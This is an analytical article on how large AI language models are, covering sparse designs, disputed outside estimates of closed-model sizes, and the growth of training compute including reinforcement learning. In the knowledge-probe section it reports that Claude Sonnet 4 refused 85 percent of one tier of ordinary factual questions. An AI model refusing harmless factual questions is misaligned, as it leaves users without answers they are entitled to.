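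All these laws come from models far smaller than the ones they are meant to guide. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many total parameters as the largest model tested by Ludziejewski and colleagues. In a later study cited by the same 2026 analysis, Krajewski and colleagues found that small-expert designs with more than 50 billion parameters matched or beat dense models at similar or lower active compute. Those models are still well short of a trillion parameters, and the best evidence at full scale is that several companies have independently chosen similar designs.

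### How far total and active counts have diverged

Total and active parameter counts diverged most clearly in DeepSeek's models. From V2 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 6.8-fold and active parameters only 2.3-fold. Among the released models in the earlier table, active counts stayed between 13 billion and 49 billion from Mixtral 8x7B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the largest total rose from 47 billion to 1.6 trillion. Some models outside the table had higher active counts, such as xAI's Grok-1 of March 2024, which has 314 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them on each token.

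Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 both use about 100 billion parameters per token. From Kimi K2 to K3, total parameters grew 2.7-fold and active parameters 3.3-fold. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 all use 3 to 4 percent of their parameters per token, and Ant Group's Ling-1T of October 2025 uses about 5 percent. Growth among these models has therefore come mainly from increasing total size, with little change in sparsity. Over the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew about 2.5-fold per year and active parameters about 1.9-fold.

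Growth looks modest over a longer period. Kimi K3 has only 1.75 times as many total parameters as Switch Transformer had in January 2021, which is growth of about 11 percent per year. This comparison excludes engineering demonstrations such as Alibaba's M6-10T. K3's 104 billion active parameters are barely more than GLaM's 97 billion. Omdia's estimate of 5 percent growth per year, published two months before K3 appeared, was fairly close for total parameters.

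It is harder to tell how much the extra parameters improve a model. DeepSeek's two V4 models offer the best public comparison, because DeepSeek trained them on almost the same number of tokens with largely the same methods. DeepSeek's own tests of the models before fine-tuning also include the older V3.2.

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) |
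|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 | 37 | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 68.3 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 73.5 | 55.2 |

V4-Pro scores 5 points higher than V4-Flash on exam questions and 25 points higher on factual recall. DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size, and reports that after fine-tuning, Flash comes close to Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason for longer. More total parameters may therefore help most with factual recall, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of active parameters, because Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters and 3.8 times as many active ones. Size is also only part of the explanation, since Flash beats V3.2 on both tests with less than half the total parameters and about a third of the active ones.

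## Estimates of the size of closed models since GPT-4

OpenAI published the parameter count of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not given an official count for any leading closed model since then. Outsiders estimate size from leaks, from the speed and price at which companies serve a model, and from tests of how much text and how many obscure facts the model has stored. Estimates for the same model often differ threefold, and sometimes more than tenfold.

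### Where the GPT-4 figure comes from

The most common estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion total parameters. The Decoder reported that in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor put the figure at one trillion, citing eight unnamed people. According to Karhade's *GPT-4* (2023), George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 on June 20 as eight models in one. At a reported 220 billion parameters each, these would total 1.76 trillion. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a report whose details soon leaked on Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarizes the leak, which describes a model with 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token.

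Hotz and SemiAnalysis describe different designs, eight times 220 billion parameters and 16 times 111 billion, but the totals are almost the same. The two accounts may therefore come from a single source and should probably not count as separate confirmations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later showed a model labeled as a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE", which many viewers took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and could know the true size, but it could also have repeated the figure then in circulation. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the figure.

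SemiAnalysis also argued that GPT-4 had to be sparse. Eight H100 chips cannot serve a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, because memory bandwidth limits them to about 27 at one byte per weight. Yet OpenAI served GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. SemiAnalysis assumed the trillion parameters, so its argument is evidence about GPT-4's design and not about its size.

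### Speed and price

In December 2024, Erdil started from the 1.8 trillion figure and estimated the sizes of newer models by comparing what companies charged and how fast they delivered text to each user.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |
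| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |

Erdil then calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour. To comfortably deliver over 100 tokens per second at GPT-4o's price and make some profit, a provider would need a model about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or 225 billion parameters. He rounded this to 200 billion and thought the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he reasoned that a very well-optimized provider might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price. Anthropic probably charges well above its costs, so Sonnet should be considerably smaller, and he guessed 400 billion parameters.

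Any error in the GPT-4 figure carries over to these estimates. If Semafor's one trillion were right, an eighth would be 125 billion.

The larger problem is that speed depends mainly on active parameters. With two of 16 experts in use, GPT-4 would have about 222 billion active parameters in its experts, and a copy an eighth the size would have 28 billion. But a model with 28 billion active parameters would have about 500 billion in total if, like DeepSeek-V3, it used 5.5 percent of its parameters on each token. So GPT-4o could be more than twice the size Erdil estimated without being noticeably slower, as long as OpenAI had the memory to hold it.

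Prices also change for reasons unrelated to size. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and charges $25 for Opus 4.8. According to *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the first Opus 4 models were slow and expensive because the Amazon chips suited to them were not yet available. If so, Anthropic could cut the price without shrinking the model. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), costs $6 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and SpaceXAI claims that it beats Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. The fourfold price gap could reflect size, profit margin or a bid for customers.

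Alan D. Thompson, who publishes widely copied estimates on LifeArchitect.ai, treats price as one of several signals of active parameters because margins vary so much between companies. Epoch AI likewise warns that prices do not necessarily reflect the cost of serving. It also found that as prompts get longer, the delay before the first token grows very differently in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models than in Claude models. Design differences therefore affect speed as well, which weakens one of Erdil's supporting arguments, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly slowed down on long texts.

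### Testing what a model knows

A model cannot deduce the founding year of a small university, so to know the year it must have stored it. Experiments suggest that language models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, so each such fact needs roughly two to five parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this limit into a way of estimating total parameters. Bojie Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a startup that makes AI assistants. His method has four steps:

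1. He collected 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 came from the public database Wikidata, 345 ask for the field and one piece of work of a named computer scientist, and he added the other 97 himself.
2. He sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first tier asks for such things as the capital of Portugal, and the last holds questions that none of the six could answer.
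3. He put the questions to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line through their scores and the logarithms of their sizes.
4. He tested each closed model and read its size off the line.

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91, and each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. Among sparse models, total parameters predict the score better than active ones (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), so the method measures total size, which speed and price mostly don't reflect. Li also predicted the size of each open model from a line fitted to the others. He came within a factor of two for 72 percent of them, and his 90 percent interval extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. His worst estimates were 490 billion for a Nemotron model with 70 billion parameters and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

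A model that scores five points lower is estimated to be half as large. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.6 percent, a gap that corresponds to a 22-fold difference in estimated size. But Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85 percent of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li therefore treats his estimates for models that refuse often, including most recent Claude models, as lower bounds.

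### The dispute over Li's estimates

In the first version of his paper, from April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion and GPT-4o had 720 billion. Two LessWrong users reran his code, and *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026) described two main problems.

One was the scoring, which in the first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Li wrote that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but his code raised negative scores to zero. This floor mostly helped small models, which guess often. Without it, the average score of models below one billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The floor therefore made the line flatter, so that a gain of 0.1 in score corresponded to a model 4.8 times as large, compared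 with 2.3 times without it. GPT-5.5 scores higher than any open model, so its estimated size depends on how far the line must be extended beyond the data.

The other problem was the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in, and the expected answer is Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

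With both corrections, the estimates were about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Opus 4.7. Benjamin and Lawrence take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to the choices behind it, and do not claim that 1.5 trillion is the true size. Removing the floor also made the line fit the open models worse, lowering R² from 0.917 to 0.815.

Li largely agreed. In a reply under the post, he wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also recalculated the estimates under different rules, and the table lists six of the results.

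| Points lost per wrong answer | Floor at zero | Open models used | R² | GPT-5.5 (trillion) | Opus 4.7 (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | all | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | yes | all | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | no | all | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | yes | all | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | no | all | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0 | no effect | sparse only | 0.673 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

Li wrote that he chose his original rules, a one-point penalty and a floor of zero, by looking for a high R² on the open models. A half-point penalty fits those models slightly better, but a good fit on open models does not settle the size of closed ones. Benjamin and Lawrence found that a quarter-point penalty gave an even higher R², 0.925, but its estimates for closed models seemed quite low to them.

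The revised paper no longer subtracts anything for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. It also drops 89 ambiguous questions and reports ranges. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Li's earlier reply used the same scoring rule and estimated 7.6 trillion. Removing the ambiguous questions changed his estimates for leading models by less than 5 percent, so most of the drop must come from other changes between the versions. The interval is probably too narrow for the largest models, because Li fitted the line to almost no open models above one trillion parameters and none above 1.6 trillion.

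### Famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts, since larger models remember them better. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 works that are almost certainly in every developer's training data, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. For 19 dense open models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, an index combining all the scores predicted size with an R² of 0.95. When models were left out of the fit, their predicted sizes were all within a factor of two of the actual ones.

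Sparse models don't follow this relationship, so Nikolić claims only lower bounds. Each bound is the larger of two figures: half the size predicted by the index, and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly outperforms. The bounds held for all 16 sparse open models he tested, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size.

Among closed models, Nikolić found at least 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Sonnet 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3 and 111 billion each for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. He takes the three equal figures as a sign that OpenAI has held its models to a fixed size, but his results for open models weaken this inference. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, with a trillion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, also have a lower bound of exactly 111 billion, because that is the size of the largest dense model they clearly beat.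 GPT-5.4 could therefore be several times larger than GPT-4o and still have the same lower bound. The comparison set also limits the Claude figures, since it has no dense model above 405 billion.

### Musk's figures for Claude and Grok

In early April 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok 4.20 was half the size of Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. According to the personal blog alby13 (2026), Grok 4.20 has about 500 billion parameters, which would give Sonnet about one trillion and Opus about five trillion.

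Musk is in a position to know the size of Grok, but his statement is weak evidence for the size of Claude. He runs a rival company, and the comparison made his own model look efficient. He may have heard the figures from people who had worked at Anthropic or repeated a published guess. Thompson had already put Opus 4.6 at roughly five trillion parameters in February, according to *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026). The first version of Li's paper seemed to support Musk, with an estimate of 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, but the revised version gives 1.6 trillion.

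Musk's statements about Grok are more useful, because they provide a rough test of Li's method on closed models. Musk told investors that Grok 5, then in training, would have six trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4 (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). That implies three trillion for each of the older models, for which Li estimates 2.1 trillion and 2.0 trillion. For Grok 4.20, Li estimates 690 billion and Musk says 500 billion. All three of Li's estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of Musk's numbers, although nobody outside the company has checked those either. If Musk's numbers are right, xAI's main model shrank sixfold between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, so a newer version is not always larger.

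### Which sizes the evidence supports

The table compares the estimates in trillions of total parameters. Li's paper gives scores of 68.6 percent for GPT-4 and 65.4 percent for GPT-4o, and the table gives the sizes that correspond to those scores on his line. The Claude rows are based on the assumption that Musk meant the 4.6 versions.

| Model | Factual recall (90% interval) | Famous texts, lower bound | Other figures |
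|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 (0.2–2.0) | | 1.8 (leaks) |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 (0.1–1.2) | 0.11 | 0.2 (Erdil) |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) | | 3 (Musk) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.7 (0.2–2.2) | | 0.5 (Musk) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 (0.2–2.5) | 0.41 | 1 (Musk) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 (0.5–5.1) | 0.43 | 5 (Musk) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 (0.3–3.4) | 0.11 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 (1.1–11.2) | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) | | |

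For most flagship models of 2025 and early 2026, the evidence supports a range of about 0.5 trillion to 5 trillion parameters. No one outside Anthropic has shown that a single figure, such as 5 trillion for Opus, is correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are probably larger, with between 1 trillion and 15 trillion. The LessWrong post on Opus 4.8 assumes about 10 trillion for the models of 2026, based on chip memory, training compute and scaling laws. This is an estimate of what companies could build and serve, not evidence that they did so.

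The size of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is harder to estimate. Li's main table omits it, and Nikolić did not test it. OpenAI described it as its largest model at the time and charged $150 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the original price of GPT-4. The description implies that it was larger than GPT-4, so above 1.8 trillion parameters if the leaks about GPT-4 are right, but there is no good basis for an upper limit.

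At least some closed models are therefore very likely larger than GPT-4. Besides GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are larger, according to Musk. GPT-5.5 probably is too, although the lower end of Li's interval, 1.5 trillion parameters, is slightly below the leaked figure for GPT-4. Comparing the two models by the same method gives stronger evidence, because GPT-5.5 scores 14 points higher, which corresponds to a model 7.6 times as large. But some of that gap may come from better training data, and the method puts GPT-4 at only a third of its reported size.

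If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, the parameter count of OpenAI's flagship model grew only about 1.4-fold per year over three years, though Li's interval is consistent with anything from a slight decline to a doubling every year. Open sparse models grew faster, at about 2.5-fold per year between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than the central estimates for most of the closed models in the table.

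## How parameter growth and token growth combine into compute growth

For dense models, growth in training compute is growth in parameters times growth in tokens processed. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, parameters grew 2.3-fold and tokens 52-fold, so compute grew 120-fold. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of models.

| From | To | Years between | Parameters | Tokens processed | Compute |
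|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 1.3 | 113 times | 1.5 times | 165 times |
| GPT-3 | PaLM | 1.9 | 3.1 times | 2.6 times | 8.0 times |
| PaLM | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 | 0.75 times | 20 times | 15 times |
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.2 | 2.3 times | 52 times | 120 times |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.75 | 1.0 times | 7.5 times | 7.5 times |

GPT-2's token count is the least certain input because OpenAI published the size of its dataset but not the number of training passes over it. The figure used here, about 205 billion tokens, is Epoch AI's compute estimate of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP divided by six times the model's 1.54 billion parameters.

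From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, compute grew by 2.08 orders of magnitude. Parameters contributed 0.36 of that and tokens 1.72, so parameters account for 18 percent of the growth in orders of magnitude. The next table gives this share for every pair, along with growth per year.

| Pair | Compute per year | Parameters per year | Tokens per year | Share from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 53 times | 40 times | 1.3 times | 93% |
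| GPT-3 to PaLM | 3.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 54% |
| PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 times | 0.88 times | 3.7 times | −11% |
| GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 times | 1.2 times | 2.6 times | 18% |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 14.5 times | 1.0 times | 14.5 times | 0% |

Training compute grew at almost the same rate before and after PaLM, a little over threefold per year, but the source of the growth changed. Until 2022, at least half of each increase came from adding parameters. After that, all of it came from training on more tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B has a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM.

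The first and last rows cover short periods, so their yearly rates are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in a single jump over 15 months. The two Llama models are only nine months apart, but they make a clean comparison because Meta kept the model size fixed and changed the amount of text. Epoch AI lists 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 7.9 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3 70B, a 9.8-fold increase. The formula gives a 7.5-fold increase, and the remaining factor of 1.3 is probably estimation error.

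### The record and the Chinchilla split

Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.51 and tokens as compute to the power 0.49, so the two should grow at almost the same rate.

| Pair | Parameters, predicted | Parameters, actual | Tokens, predicted | Tokens, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 13.5 times | 113 times | 12 times | 1.5 times |
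| GPT-3 to PaLM | 2.9 times | 3.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.6 times |
| PaLM to Llama 3.1 405B | 4.0 times | 0.75 times | 3.8 times | 20 times |
| Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B | 2.8 times | 1.0 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |

Only the step from GPT-3 to PaLM matches the prediction, and Google designed PaLM before DeepMind published the rule. The match is also misleading, because the exponents describe growth between models that have the right ratio of tokens to parameters, and both GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on far too few tokens for their size.

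Much of the shift toward tokens between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B was a correction, because GPT-3 had too many parameters for its training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with 51 billion parameters and 1.0 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B's compute would have suited one with 563 billion parameters and 11.3 trillion tokens. Parameters and tokens would each have grown 11-fold. But GPT-3 was 3.4 times larger than the size this ratio implies, and Llama 3.1 405B was 28 percent smaller, so parameters grew only 2.3-fold (11 ÷ 3.4 × 0.72). Tokens grew 52-fold, 4.7 times as much as they would have at that ratio.

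Most of that extra growth in tokens cannot happen again, because 3.4 of the 4.7 came from making up for GPT-3's having trained on fewer tokens than the rule advises. The rest came from training on more tokens than the rule advises, which developers can take further.

### Epoch AI's fivefold growth per year

On its dashboard, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times per year. The estimate is based on the five largest models by compute at any time, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

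None of the longer pairs above reaches five times per year, mainly because of the models they start and end with. GPT-3 was well ahead of the trend, so growth measured from it looks slow. A 10,000-fold rise ending at Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, would start at 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Llama 3.1 405B was behind the trend. It used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the estimated 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra seven months earlier. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2 times per year, which is inside the interval.

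An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, helps explain the 53-fold yearly rate from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Compute for all notable language models grew 9.5-fold per year from June 2017, when the Transformer appeared. Among the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed around mid-2020 to 5.0-fold per year (90 percent interval 3.1 to 7.3). According to Epoch AI, language models began far smaller than the largest systems in other fields, such as game-playing programs, and grew quickly until they caught up.

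The best models have not followed the fivefold annual rate either. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models had used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If compute had grown fivefold each year, they would have used more than 50 times as much as GPT-4. The largest runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly produce the best results.

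### Why dividing 5 by 3.7 does not give parameter growth

The growth rates for compute and language datasets come from different models and different years, so dividing one by the other does not give a reliable growth rate for parameters. The fivefold annual growth in compute describes only the largest models since 2020, whereas the 3.7-fold annual growth in datasets is a fit to 199 models from 2010 to 2025, many of them small academic experiments. Dividing the two gives 1.35-fold annual growth in parameters, which is close to the 1.2-fold annual growth from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B despite this mismatch.

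Other reasonable pairings give different results. Datasets for large models have grown 2.6- to 2.9-fold per year since 2020, which would leave 1.7- to 1.9-fold growth for parameters. For all notable language models, dividing the 9.5-fold growth in compute by the 3.7-fold growth in datasets gives 2.6-fold growth in parameters. Parameter growth could therefore be anywhere from 35 to 160 percent per year, depending on the sample. These dataset figures also count each token once, while compute depends on the number of tokens processed. The leading companies, whose models dominate the compute trend, publish few token counts, so a dataset trend mostly describes other developers' models.

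If every model in a sample obeys the compute formula, the least-squares growth rates for active parameters and tokens processed multiply exactly to the rate for compute, so dividing the compute rate by one of them gives the other. This no longer holds once some models lack one of the numbers.

Epoch AI also split compute growth into the number of chips in a training run, which grew 1.69-fold per year, the length of the run, which grew 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip, which grew 1.41-fold. These rates multiply to 3.6, but compute measured directly grew 4.2-fold per year. Many models had figures for only some of the three factors. Among those with all three, the product grew 4.3-fold per year, close to the direct measurement.

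### Sparse models with the same compute

A sparse model adds a third factor, the active share of its parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × total parameters × active share × tokens processed

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 show how much this matters. They appeared about six and a half months apart and used similar amounts of text.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 relative to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
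| Total parameters (billion) | 671 | 1,040 | 1.55 times |
| Active share | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.56 times |
| Active parameters (billion) | 37 | 32 | 0.86 times |
| Tokens processed (trillion) | 14.8 | 15.5 | 1.05 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.91 times |

Kimi K2 has about 50% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took slightly less compute to train. Epoch AI lists 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, almost the same as the results of multiplying 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

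Between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold, active parameters 1.3-fold and training tokens 2.2-fold. Pretraining compute scales with active rather than total parameters, so it grew only about threefold, to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Token growth accounted for about three-quarters of that increase, measured in orders of magnitude. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters but took only a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

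### Compute spent after pretraining

The formula covers only pretraining. Afterward, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer is called a rollout. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six, so RL needs eight operations per parameter for each rollout token. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses this count for experiments with a model of 124 million parameters. With R rollout tokens, the total is:

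training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens processed + 8 × active parameters × R

Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on five trillion rollout tokens would add 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, equal to 45 percent of the pretraining compute, without changing the parameter count or the number of pretraining tokens.

Even the longer formula omits the compute used for scoring. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and running the reward model. He recommends that papers report all three, since a larger reward model uses more compute per token and leaves less of a fixed budget for rollouts and updates. RL also uses chips less efficiently. For their cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in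 pretraining and 5 to 20 percent in RL, and an appendix gives an even lower RL range of 1 to 10 percent. RL therefore makes up a larger share of a developer's bill than of its operations.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Then developers found ways to scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

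Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be replaced by one that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold figure is rough, is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because post-training at that scale needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data. OpenAI was short of time, since competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding, so it scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. All of this is inference from outside OpenAI, but SemiAnalysis gives a compatible account, in which o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the GPT-4o base model. If that is right,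 the pretraining formula gives the same compute for all of these models, so it would show no growth over a period when they improved rapidly.

Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so post-training would soon be so large that further growth would require a larger total budget. At that rate, post-training compute would have grown from 1 percent of pretraining compute in September 2024 to parity by May 2025. Yet in June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining, so actual growth was probably slower. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and an independent estimate of its compute would test that prediction.

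The clearest public examples, both from 2026, come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model and used more compute after pretraining than it took to pretrain that model. For the later Composer 2.5, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor reports that 85 percent of the compute went into "additional training and RL". If the remaining 15 percent was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as for Kimi K2, the total was about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times what the pretraining formula gives. But "additional training" may include further pretraining, which Cursor did for Composer 2. A company that starts from someone else's model will also use an unusually large share of its compute on later stages.

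Estimates for the leading companies suggest the same trend but are much less certain. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a SemiAnalysis chart of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share used for pretraining falls from 67 to 7 percent, while the share used for post-training and RL rises from 5 to 55 percent. The later quarters are estimates. The chart covers the companies' whole computing capacity, including service to users, so it does not show that a single model gets eight times as much compute after pretraining as during it.

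Lambert's talk also suggests why RL has come to use so much compute. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median math or science rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Other models often grade the results, and OpenAI has estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20 percent as much compute as producing the output being monitored.

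By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in the same month as Cursor's first announcement, describes pretraining as highly compute-intensive and post-training as only moderately so. That description fits the training methods of 2024 better than those of the companies now scaling RL.

Research on how best to split compute between pretraining and RL is at an early stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran RL on models of 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from copies saved at 8 to 11 points during pretraining. With small budgets, the best split put nearly all compute into pretraining, because RL could not make up for a weak starting model. The best RL share rose as budgets grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) agrees about small budgets but finds that the best RL share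 eventually falls again, with pretraining keeping the largest share throughout. The papers disagree about large budgets, which the leading companies use, and neither tested models as large as those companies' models.

### Synthetic data, repeated passes and circular entries

Generating synthetic training text takes compute that the formula does not include. A dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to generate a trillion tokens. That is about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Whether generation counts toward the new model's training compute depends on the definition used. Epoch AI points out that the same is true of the compute used to train the larger model that generated the text.

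Denain and Wu do not count synthetic data, experiments or unreleased models as part of final training runs. They estimate that final runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax, or 12.2 percent without MiniMax's video models. Total development compute can therefore grow while the final run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened with GPT-5, since OpenAI's projected research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

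Using dataset size in place of tokens processed causes errors when the number of passes over the data differs between models. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the training dataset grew 47-fold and the parameter count grew 113-fold, which multiply to 5,300-fold growth in compute. Compute actually grew about 165-fold, because OpenAI made roughly 20 passes over GPT-2's small dataset and less than one, on average, over GPT-3's.

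GPT-4 may also have been trained on its data more than once. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 4.9 trillion data points, which is about 6.5 trillion tokens if the data points are words. One pass would imply 540 billion active parameters, but the leaked design has only about 222 billion in its active experts. Two passes would imply 270 billion, which leaves a plausible number for attention and the other shared parts. This calculation depends on a leak and on an entry that Epoch AI calls speculative.

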